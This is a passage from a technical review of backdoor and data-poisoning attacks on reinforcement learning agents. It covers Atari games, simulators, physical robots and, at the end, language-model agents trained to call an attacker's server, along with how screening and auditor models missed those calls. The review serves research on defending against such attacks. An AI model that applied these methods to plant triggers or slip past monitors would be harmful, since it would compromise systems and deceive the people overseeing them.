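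Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on two Atari games and four other tasks: racing a car, merging on a motorway, driving a small robot car around obstacles using distance sensors, and trading Bitcoin using past prices. The poisoning rate was at most 0.5%, and 0.005% for Bitcoin. They compared the attack with TrojDRL's weaker attack and a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger. The table again gives attack success first, then benign return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's, capped at 100%.

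| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, weaker attacker | BadRL, hand-made trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Car racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Motorway merging | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Robot car | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |

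TrojDRL's near-perfect results in Atari do not reliably predict how it performs on other tasks. In car racing, the agents often ignored the trigger and had also mostly lost the ability to race. Motorway merging was hard to attack because the task was to merge left and the target action was to merge right, which can cause a crash. Bitcoin trading was easier to attack, probably because the agent can reverse a bad trade the next day.

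SleeperNets' perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, because the table shows each attack at its best setting, and Rathbun and colleagues tried at least six settings per task for SleeperNets but only two for each rival. At other settings, SleeperNets sometimes failed. Its success rate in car racing ranged from 22% to 100%. One setting in Bitcoin trading gave an average of 66.7% with a standard deviation of 57.7%, which is what you would get if two agents always obeyed the trigger and the third never did.

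Rathbun and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on the merging task. With the trigger in 0.1% of steps, attack success was 1.1%. At 0.25%, it jumped to 95.1%. At 5%, the agents still responded to the trigger, but their benign return fell to 77.4% of normal. A wide range of rates lay between too little tampering and too much, so the attacker would not have needed to choose the rate precisely on this task.

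The paper also reports much lower rates, down to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading. The attacker achieves these by pausing whenever the agent already obeys the trigger every time. But SleeperNets adds the trigger only to records of finished episodes, so the attacker never sees the agent react to it during an episode. To know when to pause, the attacker must be able to test the agent's current policy, so these figures are weak evidence of what an attacker with less access could do.

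### Keeping rewards in range

Kiourti and colleagues treated +1 and −1 as normal rewards because they scaled all rewards to lie between those values. But Q*bert never gives a negative reward, so the game itself could not produce a penalty of −1. In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues applied a stricter standard, limiting every attacker to the range of rewards observed so far in the task.

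The paper's own attack, Q-Incept, also rewrites the recorded actions. It concentrates on steps where the agent did unusually well or badly, which the attacker identifies by training a separate value network while the agent is learning.

Rathbun and colleagues trained five agents with PPO for each attack and task. The new tasks included Frogger, Pacman and CAGE-2, a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network and the attack's target action is to do nothing. The TrojDRL results here are for its stronger form. The number of triggered steps is an upper limit, calculated by multiplying the poisoning rate by the length of training.

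| Task | Poisoning rate (triggered steps) | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% (45,000) | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% (30,000) | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% (120,000) | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% (15,000) | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Network defence | 1% (50,000) | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Motorway merging | 10% (10,000) | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
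| Robot car | 0.1% (3,000) | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

Limiting the rewards severely weakened the older attacks almost everywhere except in Breakout. Raising the poisoning rate did not help. In Frogger, tripling it from 0.1% to 0.3% lowered SleeperNets' success from 46% to zero and TrojDRL's from 44% to 4%. Q-Incept depended on rewriting actions. When Rathbun and colleagues removed that step on the network-defence task, its success stayed below 5%.

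A higher poisoning rate also doesn't always mean that the agent sees the trigger more times. The rate was 10% on the merging task and 0.025% in TrojDRL, but training on the merging task lasted only 100,000 steps, so the agent saw the trigger at most 10,000 times, compared with 20,000 in TrojDRL. The attack does become much less successful when the trigger appears too few times. In Q*bert, Q-Incept reached 98.3% with at most about 4,500 triggered steps, but only 21.1% with about 1,500.

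Short training probably explains part of the weak result on merging, because the attacker's value network also had little time to train. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a value network already well trained on the task, the attack's success rate rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. As with BadRL, an attacker who can practise on the task beforehand has a large advantage.

Q-Incept's agents mostly still performed well when the trigger was absent. On merging, their benign return was 14.85, compared with about 15.1 for the two older attacks. Those attacks had barely worked, so their returns give a rough idea of normal performance. Performance may have suffered on Pacman, where Q-Incept's agents averaged 583 points against 666 for SleeperNets', and 457 against 585 at a lower poisoning rate. Scores varied a lot between agents, so this could be chance, but Q-Incept's agents scored lower at both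 rates.

In a smaller experiment using DQN on Q*bert, clean agents averaged 13,724 points. Poisoned agents averaged 14,092 points at one poisoning rate and 13,574 at another, with attack success of 92.6% and 88.5%, respectively. The attacker here altered experience each time the learner drew it from the replay buffer, which requires even deeper access than editing each episode once.

The latest experiments return to Atari games. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces SpecDRL, which uses a less noticeable trigger, concentrates on the most influential steps, and adjusts rewards to keep the agent's value estimates consistent. The paper reports that the attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time across 12 Atari environments and preserves ordinary performance. Kiourti and colleagues used half as many games, but the same kind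 of task.

### How far the results generalise

The five papers report on 35 tasks, counting each task once per paper, and 28 of them are Atari games. Breakout, which appears in at least four of the papers, is also the easiest target found so far. The success rates on merging and network defence are lower, and they are better evidence about tasks in which one wrong move has lasting consequences.

Even in the non-Atari tasks, the agent chooses from a small set of actions. Where the original task had continuous controls, such as steering by any angle, Rathbun and colleagues divided them into a few fixed choices. This makes a target action easy to define and count, but the experiments do not show how well the same methods would work on a robot arm that receives continuous motor commands.

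Most of the triggers were conspicuous. In the image-based tasks, both Kiourti and colleagues and Rathbun and colleagues used a visible patch that the games would never display. For Bitcoin trading in *SleeperNets*, and for network defence and the robot car in *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues added an extra input used only to signal the trigger. They did this so that no ordinary observation could be confused with a triggered one and the comparison would depend only on the poisoning method. This is sensible for comparing attacks, but it probably makes the backdoor easier to learn than a trigger that resembles something in the task would. An attacker also can't normally add an input to somebody else's agent.

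The number of training runs is also small. If an attack succeeds on three agents out of three, a standard 95% confidence limit still allows for a true failure rate of up to 63%. With five out of five, the limit is 45%. Similar results across several tasks make such high failure rates unlikely, but choosing the best setting after seeing the results makes them more likely. The experiments establish that these backdoors are possible, but they are much less informative about how often an attacker with one attempt would succeed.

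### Which results an interceptor could match

An attacker who controls only the network link between the learner and the simulator can carry out TrojDRL's weaker attack if the simulator calculates the reward. The attack requires changing observations, reading the agent's actions, and changing rewards, all of which then travel over the link. It requires no knowledge of the agent's neural network and no access to the training machine, so the Atari results for the weaker attacker apply here too. They do not apply if the developer's own program calculates the reward, because the link then carries no reward to change.

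The other attacks require more access. BadRL needs the agent's gradients to tune its trigger and a practice simulator to choose when to attack. SleeperNets needs access to completed episodes on the training machine. SpecDRL also needs completed episodes, because it chooses steps partly by how much reward was still to come. Q-Incept has to rewrite the actions in the learner's memory. An interceptor normally can't do this, because the learner keeps its own record of the action it chose, even if the interceptor makes the simulator carry out a different one.

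Outside Atari, the best available evidence of how often an interceptor would succeed is therefore TrojDRL's weaker attack in the *SleeperNets* comparison. It succeeded between 57% and 98% of the time on the four non-Atari tasks, sometimes greatly reducing ordinary performance, and the 98% was for Bitcoin trading with its added input. Those attacks could also use rewards outside the natural range. With rewards kept in range, even the stronger form of TrojDRL succeeded less than 55% of the time on every task except Breakout.

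## Experiments in which the rewards are left alone

An interceptor who cannot reach the rewards may still be able to alter every observation. Several experiments have planted backdoors without changing any rewards, so *Angel or Demon* (2026) is too strict when it describes the ability to alter both observations and rewards as a requirement. In each of these experiments, though, the attacker had something else that an interceptor on a sensor feed would normally lack.

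### Why true rewards work against a trigger

A mark that appears at random and hides nothing leaves the delivery robot's true rewards unchanged, so for every state $s$ and action $a$ the best achievable values are equal with and without it:

$$Q^*(\delta(s),a)=Q^*(s,a)$$

The best action for an image is therefore the same with or without the mark, and a robot that learned perfectly would ignore the mark.

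*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) proves two related results for an attacker who attaches a message to each observation. The message depends only on the current state, and the rule for choosing it stays fixed throughout training. The attacker cannot hide anything from the agent, change rewards or the environment, see the agent's actions, or read its network.

The first result concerns an agent that stores its policy as a table. If the rows for different messages start out the same, the attacker cannot influence the agent's behavior at any point in training. The agent sees only one message in each state, so it updates only one row per state, and a different message would only change which of the identical rows it updates. The second result is that any agent whose learning algorithm is certain to find an optimal policy still finds one, with the same return as before,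 although the messages may slow it down.

The first result does not apply to neural networks, because they share weights between observations. Lu and colleagues exploited this in three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum and moving a robot arm to a point. The attacker sent the agent one set of messages during training and another set afterwards, to make it pursue the attacker's goal, such as moving the arm to a different point. The agent achieved these goals nearly as well as one trained directly for them.

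The messages sent during training mattered most clearly in the arm task. When those messages came from a random rule, even an attacker who could practise on the finished agent failed to reach the best score.

Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to planting a backdoor through observations alone, but Lu and colleagues had to train more than eight million agents from scratch to find good messages for the pole-balancing task. This took only two hours on four graphics processors because the task is tiny. Doing the same for a robot that learns from camera images would take far more computing, and the attacker would need a close copy of the training set-up. The attack also differs from the backdoors described so far, since every training observation carried a message and the attacker kept adjusting the messages after training to steer the agent. The results show how well the attacker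 reached its goals, but not how well the agents still performed their own task.

The second proof also depends on the message being separate from the real observation. In a further test, Lu and colleagues let the attacker add its signal to the agent's readings. Two different states could then look alike, which can change what the best policy is, and the attacker harmed learning much more. An interceptor who overwrites camera images can also make different states look alike, but the test showed damage to the agent's general performance, which is easier to notice than a backdoor.

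### Working through the network's weights

Foley and colleagues also relied on the way a network shares its weights between observations, but their attacker could read those weights. An ordinary learning step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the agent's training loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. Let $L$ measure how far the agent is from taking the attacker's chosen action when it sees the trigger, and let $h$ be the gradient of $L$. To a first approximation, the learning step changes $L$ by

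$$-\eta\, g\cdot h$$

If $g$ and $h$ point in similar directions, $g\cdot h$ is positive and $L$ falls. The attacker cannot set $g$ directly, but makes small changes to the training images that bring $g$ closer to the direction of $h$. The rewards can all be true, because the attack does not depend on making the target action look highly rewarded.

In Breakout, the trigger was a translucent watermark over part of the screen. Foley and colleagues altered 5% of the training data and trained four agents for each of the game's four possible target actions. When the watermark was present, the agents chose the target action with an average probability between 97.2% and 99.5%. Without it, their average scores ranged from 192 to 236, depending on the target action. Foley and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minor.

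A separate test used Seaquest, a harder game with 18 actions. The attacker wanted the agent to misbehave in one chosen state, without a watermark. A clean agent usually moved up and right while firing in that state, and scored an average of 1,696 points per episode. The table gives the probability of the target action in the chosen state, then the average score, with 25% of the training data altered. Each cell is an average over ten agents.

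| Target action | Smaller image changes | Larger image changes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% / 1,126 | 93% / 948 |
| Down | 30% / 951 | 66% / 858 |
| Down and left | 79% / 927 | 85% / 842 |
| Up and right | 76% / 1,979 | 88% / 2,139 |

For three of the four target actions, the agents scored about half to two thirds as much as the clean agent. A developer who knew what a clean agent should score would have good reason to investigate. The exception was moving up and right, which differs from the clean agent's usual choice only in not firing. The clean score is not an average over ten agents, so some of the gap could be chance, but six averages were well below it. Observation changes that hardly affected play in Breakout therefore lowered scores much more in a harder game, where the attacker needed to alter more data.

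The formula also helps to explain why the attack failed in Breakout when Foley and colleagues calculated the image changes on a network other than the victim's. The victim chose the target action with a probability of 0% for all four targets. The researchers suggest this happened because the two networks had started from different random weights and were probably at different stages of training.

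Either difference could matter because both $g$ and $h$ depend on $\theta$, so a change that aligns them for one network may do nothing useful for another. The weights also change with every update. An interceptor on a camera cable is in the same position as the attacker who failed. That failure came in an early test on a single game, so it doesn't prove that such an attack is impossible. But it does mean the successful results are evidence about an attacker who can read the training machine's memory, not about an interceptor.

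An attacker without the weights can still do other damage. Behzadan and Munir trained a replica of the victim's network alongside it and used the replica to calculate changes to the game images. According to *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), these changes pushed the agent towards always losing in almost as few training steps as a normal agent needs to reach its best performance. The attacker did need to know the reward function. One likely reason for the different outcome is that an agent can lose at Pong in many ways, whereas a backdoor requires it to respond to one signal in one particular way and stay good at everything else.

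### Copying demonstrations instead of learning from rewards

If true rewards protect an agent from a false association, removing them should make observation changes more effective. Behavioural cloning can test this because it trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, without using rewards.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, studied a simulated racing car that learns from images. They added a small patch to some of the images in which the demonstrator had accelerated, and left the recorded actions alone. Altering 2.31% of the whole dataset was enough to make the trained policy accelerate almost every time it saw the patch. Over ten training runs, the rate was 96.5%, compared with 30.8% for a policy trained on unaltered data. Without the patch, the two policies' average scores were 839 and 841, respectively.

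The scores stayed close to normal until the patch appeared in more than 70% to 80% of the acceleration images, so an attacker could alter far more data than necessary before ordinary performance fell. The harm also depended heavily on timing. The average score fell from 833 to 795 when the patch appeared in up to 100 randomly chosen steps, but to about −4,700 when the attacker chose the moments.

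The attacker therefore succeeded here by changing only the observations, without knowing anything about the network that would later learn from the data. But as with the other dataset attacks, the result does not carry over to an attacker who intercepts a live feed. Kalra and colleagues' attacker already knew which action went with each image. The policy was also never penalized for accelerating at the wrong moment, whereas a reinforcement learning agent would be.

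### A simulator that changes what actions do

An attacker can also leave the reward calculation alone and change what the agent is rewarded for. Earlier work did this without triggers. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under mild conditions, an attacker can teach an agent almost any policy by changing either the rewards or how the environment responds to actions. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that an attacker who sits between the agent and the environment can force an efficient learner to follow the attacker's policy by replacing some of the learner's actions. The number of replaced actions grows more slowly than the length of training.

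This approach needs something worse to put in place of disobedience, which the action-only attacker in Rangi and colleagues' counterexample did not have.

Daze, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues introduced in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, avoids this problem by letting the agent take the target action without losing reward. Suppose a robot is trained in a malicious simulator, and the target action is to turn right. When the robot sees the trigger and chooses to turn right, the simulator does not carry out the turn, and training continues as if the trigger had never appeared. If the robot chooses anything else, the simulator moves it at random for a while. The developer's program then calculates true rewards for what happened in the simulation, and random driving earns low ones.

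For example, suppose that in one corridor going forward is worth 0.9, stopping 0.7, and turning left or right 0.2 each. A random move is then worth 0.5 on average. If the robot obeys the trigger, it keeps its ordinary choice, which is worth 0.9. If it disobeys, it gets at most 0.5 on average. Obeying is better even though a real right turn would be a poor move, because the robot doesn't experience the result of that turn until somebody shows it the trigger after training.

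Daze leaves the rewards alone, but it changes more than the observations. It inserts the trigger, marks the observations during the random period, and overrides the agent's actions.

The proofs assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. Rathbun and colleagues first define a "reasonable" policy as one that beats a random choice of action in every state:

$$V_\pi^M(s)>\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\mathcal{U}(A)}\left[Q_\pi^M(s,a')\right]$$

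Here $\mathcal{U}(A)$ means choosing uniformly from the available actions. The assumption is that for any policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy does better. Under this assumption, Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the altered process $M'$:

- A policy that is optimal in $M'$ always takes the target action in triggered states.
- A policy that is optimal in $M'$ is also optimal in the ordinary states of the real task $M$.

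The second theorem follows quite directly from the first. An agent that always obeys the trigger never loses control, so its task is the ordinary one except at the triggered steps.

The assumption can fail in a state where every action is equally good, such as a junction between two routes of the same length. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the results should usually still hold, as long as random moves could take the agent to a state where its choice of action matters. That seems reasonable for most robot tasks, where moving at random soon causes trouble. Like the earlier theorems, these results concern only optimal policies.

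They tested the attack on four Atari games and on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: making a two-legged "cheetah" run, making a one-legged robot hop, and moving an arm to a point. The MuJoCo tasks have continuous controls, so an action counts as a success if every motor command is close to the target. All the agents in the table learned with PPO, and each number is an average over five training runs.

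| Task | Steps with the trigger | Further steps with random actions | Attack success | Benign return | Return of unpoisoned agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
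| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

The benign returns are close to or above normal, though the small differences mean less if scores vary widely between runs. The poisoning rate understates the tampering because it leaves out the steps with random actions. In Half Cheetah, the simulator interfered in about 3% of steps, three times the stated rate.

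In the Atari games, SleeperNets and Q-Incept succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, so the attacker lost very little by giving up access to rewards. On the MuJoCo tasks, Daze did far better than the older attacks. TrojDRL succeeded between 20% and 66% of the time and SleeperNets less than 8%. But both older attacks were designed for agents with a few fixed actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous controls. They acknowledge that better adaptations might succeed more often, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Daze's own success rates.

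Those rates also depend on the attacker choosing good settings. Across sixteen combinations of settings tried on Hopper, average attack success ranged from 25% to 98%. The MuJoCo experiments, like some of the earlier ones, used an added input to signal the trigger, but Rathbun and colleagues used images for two further robot tasks. Attack success on those tasks was 92.3% and 93.2% in simulation, and the researchers then moved the policies to physical robots.

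The attack also worked with other learning algorithms. With TD3, which is often used for continuous control, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on all three MuJoCo tasks. On Half Cheetah, clean agents scored 14,352 with TD3 but only 1,736 with PPO, so the PPO agents had not learned to run very well. The poisoned TD3 agents averaged 14,660, which shows that agents can perform much better than the PPO agents did and still have the backdoor. The Hopper comparison is unreliable because the paper gives the same clean return and standard deviation for TD3 as for PPO, probably through a copying error.

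Results were less consistent with DQN. At the same poisoning rate, attack success was 96.5% in Q*bert but 74.1% in Breakout, where it varied widely between agents. A higher poisoning rate raised success in Breakout to 90.1%.

Daze is strong evidence that a developer cannot rule out a backdoor by protecting the reward calculation. It is weaker evidence about an interceptor, because someone who can only alter images on their way to the agent cannot make the simulator ignore a right turn or drive the robot at random. An interceptor who also handles the commands going to the simulator could do some of this, but the experiments tested a malicious simulator, not a tampered connection.

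### An opponent that loses on purpose

An attacker may not need to tamper with any message if it can take part in the agent's training. Developers often train game-playing agents against opponents they download. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studied what a malicious opponent could do using only legal moves.

The opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it makes a short sequence of moves that serves as the trigger. If the victim responds with the sequence of actions the attacker wants, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. In Pong, for example, it avoids the ball. The victim's observations and rewards are all genuine, but the victim gets more reward after responding to the trigger this way, so it learns to repeat the response.

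Liu and colleagues tested the attack in two-player versions of Pong, Boxing and Surround, a game in which players try not to hit walls. The opponent had a 3% chance of starting the trigger at each opportunity. Trained victims completed the whole target sequence after 31% to 91% of triggers, depending on the game, the learning algorithm and the type of network. Networks with a longer memory were more vulnerable. In Boxing with PPO, the success rate was 91.3% for a network with memory and 35.0% for one that saw only the ten latest frames. A likely reason is that the victim has to connect the reward for responding with something that happened earlier.

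These rates are mostly lower than those of the other attacks, but the victim has to take four particular actions in a row. In one version of Surround, the victim did so after 83.2% of triggers. The same sequence made up only 0.7% of its play against normal opponents, so even a success rate of one in three can be a large change in behaviour.

The harm can also be large. In Boxing, the more vulnerable PPO agent's average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent spent 30% of the time on trigger moves, but only to 75.1 when the opponent spent 5% of the time on them.

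Liu and colleagues call the attack stealthy because measures such as return and episode length look normal during training, but their Pong results only partly support this. For one type of network trained with PPO, trigger rates of 1% and 2% gave a return of 18.8 against a normal opponent, compared with 18.9 for a clean agent. At those rates, though, the trigger worked only about a third of the time. At 3% the return dropped to 15.3, and at 5% to 12.2. The training return also fell, from 19.4 for the clean agent to 15.8 at the 3% rate. A developer without a clean agent for comparison might still accept these lower returns.

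The attacker needs no access to the victim's network, observations or reward signal. It must be trained beforehand, both to play well and to lose quickly, and it must be able to recognise the victim's actions from what it observes in the game. Liu and colleagues also point out that the opponent has to track its own reward and switch between behaviours, which requires some program code in addition to a neural network. The danger is limited to training that involves other agents, so a delivery robot learning alone in a simulated building would not face such an opponent, though one learning alongside other robots might.

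None of these experiments planted a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent using only the access of someone on its sensor feed.

| Study | What the attacker left untouched | What the attacker still needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Rewards, actions, the environment and the network's weights | A message in every observation, and extensive rehearsal on similar agents | Close to full control in three simple tasks |
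| Foley and colleagues | Rewards and actions | The network's current weights | 97% to 99.5% in Breakout with a watermark; 0% in the Breakout test without the weights |
| Kalra and colleagues | Recorded actions; there were no rewards | Write access to the demonstrations | 96% to nearly 100% in a racing task |
| Rathbun and colleagues | Rewards | Control over observations and over how the simulator carries out actions | 92% to 98% in MuJoCo and 98% to 99.9% in Atari, with PPO |
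| Liu and colleagues | The victim's observations, actions and reward signal | A place as the victim's opponent, and practice in the same game | 31% to 91% in three two-player games |

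## Evidence from robots, language-model agents and systems in use

In games and simulators, an attacker can usually insert an identical trigger every time. A physical trigger looks different from each angle and distance, and a robot may have other sensors that the attacker cannot access. Three research groups have tested backdoors on physical robots.

### Daze on two robots

Rathbun and colleagues trained policies in the malicious simulator described earlier and then ran them on physical robots. In the Intersection task, a small wheeled Turtlebot2 has to wait at a crossing until a second Turtlebot has passed. In the Waiter task, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both policies observe only depth-camera images, in which each pixel records a distance. The target action was to accelerate straight ahead in Intersection and to turn sharply left while accelerating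 in Waiter.

The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% given earlier for these tasks come from simulation, although the paper lists them under the heading "Real World Environments". In simulation, the poisoned policies earned returns about 5% below normal in Intersection and 11% below normal in Waiter. The Waiter returns varied so much between training runs that the drop could be due to chance.

The researchers measured the physical robots' forward and turning speeds. For each task, they report the speeds from two runs of a poisoned policy, with and without the trigger, and provide videos. They give no success rate or return for these robots.

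The trigger greatly changed how both robots behaved. Without it, the Turtlebot waited for the other robot and then crossed. With the trigger in view, it drove forward, almost never turned, and hit the other robot. In one video it had begun to stop before it saw the trigger, then drove on and crashed. The Fetch robot accelerated forward with or without the trigger, so the backdoor showed only in its turning speed. Normally it turned by varying amounts to balance the ball and reach the table. With the trigger, it turned left almost all the time, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

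These runs show that a backdoor learned in simulation can still work with real sensors, even though the real images were noisier. There were too few runs to show how often this happens. The researchers also made the transfer easier by building real rooms almost the same size as the simulated ones and surrounding them with flat walls.

The paper describes no hardware run that showed the trigger object to an unpoisoned policy, so it does not measure how an ordinary robot would react to an unfamiliar object. General confusion is still an unlikely explanation for the robots' behavior, because each one made the particular movement the attacker had chosen.

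### When the attacker controls only the image

Huang and colleagues attacked a TurtleBot3, a robot whose task was to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It has a colour camera and a laser scanner that gives the policy 36 distance readings. The attacker's trigger is a printed patch on the floor, which appears in the camera image but does not change the distance readings.

Write the observation as $(x,s)$, where $x$ is the image and $s$ is the set of distance readings. The patch changes $x$ to $\tilde x$, but $s$ still depends on where the robot is. The same patch therefore produces different observations in different places:

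$$(\tilde x,s_1)\neq(\tilde x,s_2)$$

The network combines the image with the distances before it chooses an action, so its response to the patch can depend on both. For example, if the patch mostly appeared near walls during training, a delivery robot may learn to turn right when the patch is visible and a wall is close, but not react to the same patch in the middle of a wide lobby.

Huang and colleagues tried to make the backdoor more reliable by training with many versions of the patch. They argue that the training loss then varies less with the distance readings than it would with a single patch, but they do not prove this. Let $\ell(p,s)$ measure how far the robot is from the target action when it sees patch $p$ with distances $s$. For a given policy, a standard result about variance gives

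$$\operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}_p[\ell(p,s)]\big)\le\mathbb{E}_p\big[\operatorname{Var}_s(\ell(p,s))\big]$$

The loss averaged over many patches therefore varies no more than the loss for a typical single patch, though the loss for a well-chosen single patch could vary even less. The deployed robot also sees one printed patch, so nothing is averaged when the attacker uses the backdoor. For both reasons, the case for the method depends on the measurements.

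The researchers trained in simulation and tested on the physical robot. They used PPO and TRPO, a related policy-gradient method. Unpoisoned robots reached the goal in 91.1% of trials with PPO and 93.4% with TRPO. Each cell in the table lists attack success first, then how often the poisoned robot reached the goal without the patch.

| Attack | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | 83.5% / 89.1% | 76.3% / 90.7% |
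| BadRL | 57.0% / 87.3% | 46.5% / 88.2% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% / 85.6% | 43.9% / 82.5% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% / 88.7% | 11.9% / 87.9% |

SleeperNets had succeeded every time at its best settings in its developers' simulations. Its poor result here is a reason not to assume that simulated success rates will hold on real robots. The result may also be partly due to the robot's continuous controls, which SleeperNets was not designed for.

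The experiment does not show how much of the unreliability comes from the distance readings. Attack success fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, and to 56.7% when the patch's size, angle and lighting were instead kept constant during training. Both changes affect how well the robot recognises a patch as its appearance changes, which would also be a problem for a robot with only a camera. Huang and colleagues did not test a camera-only robot. Partial control is a plausible cause of the failures, but changes in the patch's appearance could explain many of them.

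The paper does not give the number of trials, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The 83.5% may also include some ordinary driving, because one of the four target behaviours was to drive straight ahead and the robot was already rewarded for forward speed. The paper does not report how often an unpoisoned robot would drive straight ahead on reaching the patch.

The attack left the rewards and distance readings unchanged during training, but it required the access to the training code described earlier. Huang and colleagues started with a policy that already drove well and alternated ordinary updates on clean data with updates that trained it towards the target action. They also adjusted the program that generated the patches based on the network's response to them, which requires access to the network's weights. The 83.5% is therefore evidence of what a malicious trainer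 can do.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, that learned from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards. The researchers altered the images and recorded movements in five demonstrations, a tenth of the total. Across two tasks on each arm, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs with the trigger, and the arms completed their ordinary task in 37 of 40 runs without it. The paper gives no results for unpoisoned arms, so it is unclear whether the poisoning reduced ordinary performance.

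This study also shows that industrial controllers can restrict what a backdoor makes a machine do. They clip or stop movements that exceed set limits on speed, torque or force, so a violent target action might never reach the motors. In these tests the arm dropped the part it was lifting, and the controller did not stop it because the movement was within the limits.

### Language-model agents and the tools they call

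A language model acting as an agent follows a similar loop. Its observation is text, including the user's request and the results from tools such as search engines. Its action is the text it writes next, which may call another tool. Anyone who runs one of those tools controls part of what the agent observes.

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied an attacker in that position. They used the openly available Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Before reinforcement learning, they added examples to the models' training data in which the assistant forwarded a question to the attacker's server and used the reply. The models learned this behavior weakly, calling the server in 0% to 0.2% of cases.

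The researchers then trained the models by ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions, without tampering with the reward for correct answers. The attacker's server always returned the right answer. By the end of training, the models called the server on 40% to 98% of training questions, depending on the experiment, and on 13% to 30% of questions from datasets they had not trained on.

The training algorithm, called GRPO, generates several answers to each question and compares their rewards. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

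$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers to a hard question, and only the one that called the server is right. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, that answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and the others have about −0.58. The update makes calling the server more likely.

Although true rewards work against an attacker who only adds a meaningless mark to a camera image, they help the attacker here. The server's reply contains the answer to the question, so the model gets more reward by requesting it.

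The calculation also suggests why the attack needed earlier poisoning. If none of the answers in a group calls the server, training has no call to reinforce. At a rate of 0.2%, a call would appear about once every eight training steps with the 64 answers per step used in the Qwen set-up. When Lai and colleagues started from a Qwen model trained on fewer poisoned examples, reinforcement learning did not strengthen the behaviour.

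The attacker had several other advantages. The training environment allowed the model to contact outside servers, and the attacker's server had to stay reachable throughout. The server also held the correct answers to every training and test question, because the questions came from public datasets. Lai and colleagues say it would be hard in practice to both poison the earlier stage and keep such a server running.

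In the simplest version of the experiment, the examples taught the model to call the server on any question. This version has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used for robots and games. In another version, the model was meant to call the server only when the question contained a certain phrase. On unfamiliar questions, the rate at which Qwen called the server rose from about 1% to about 30% with the phrase and stayed at zero without it. Claude Haiku's backdoor was less selective. It called the server about 73% of the time with the phrase, but also about 7% of the time without it.

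A false observation could also give a model a lasting preference. When the server added a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its answers, Qwen began to repeat the recommendation in its own answers. It had mentioned the brand in 7% of its answers to new printer questions, and this rose to 68%. Lai and colleagues found that the preference persisted even when Qwen did not call the server. Claude Haiku refused to copy the advertisement but remained vulnerable to the main attack.

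In one Qwen run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the share of answers that called the server rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the accuracy gain probably came from the attacker's answers, so accuracy alone gave a misleading picture of what the model was learning.

Reading the transcripts did not reliably expose the problem either. Llama Guard, a program that screens text for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled transcripts, none of which contained a call to the server. The researchers then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. It flagged 22 transcripts, only one of them correctly (4.5% precision).

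The 4.5% measures false alarms. It also comes from a single auditing model. The paper does not report how many of the calls its sample contained, so the share the auditor missed is unknown. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have found them.

In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the attacker hid text in web pages that a strong model visited while collecting training examples. The text changed the strong model's actions, and a smaller model trained on records of those actions learned the attacker's behaviour. This is similar to tampering with a robot's camera, since the attacker changed only what the strong model observed. But the smaller model learned by copying examples, so its training included no reward that could discourage the behaviour.

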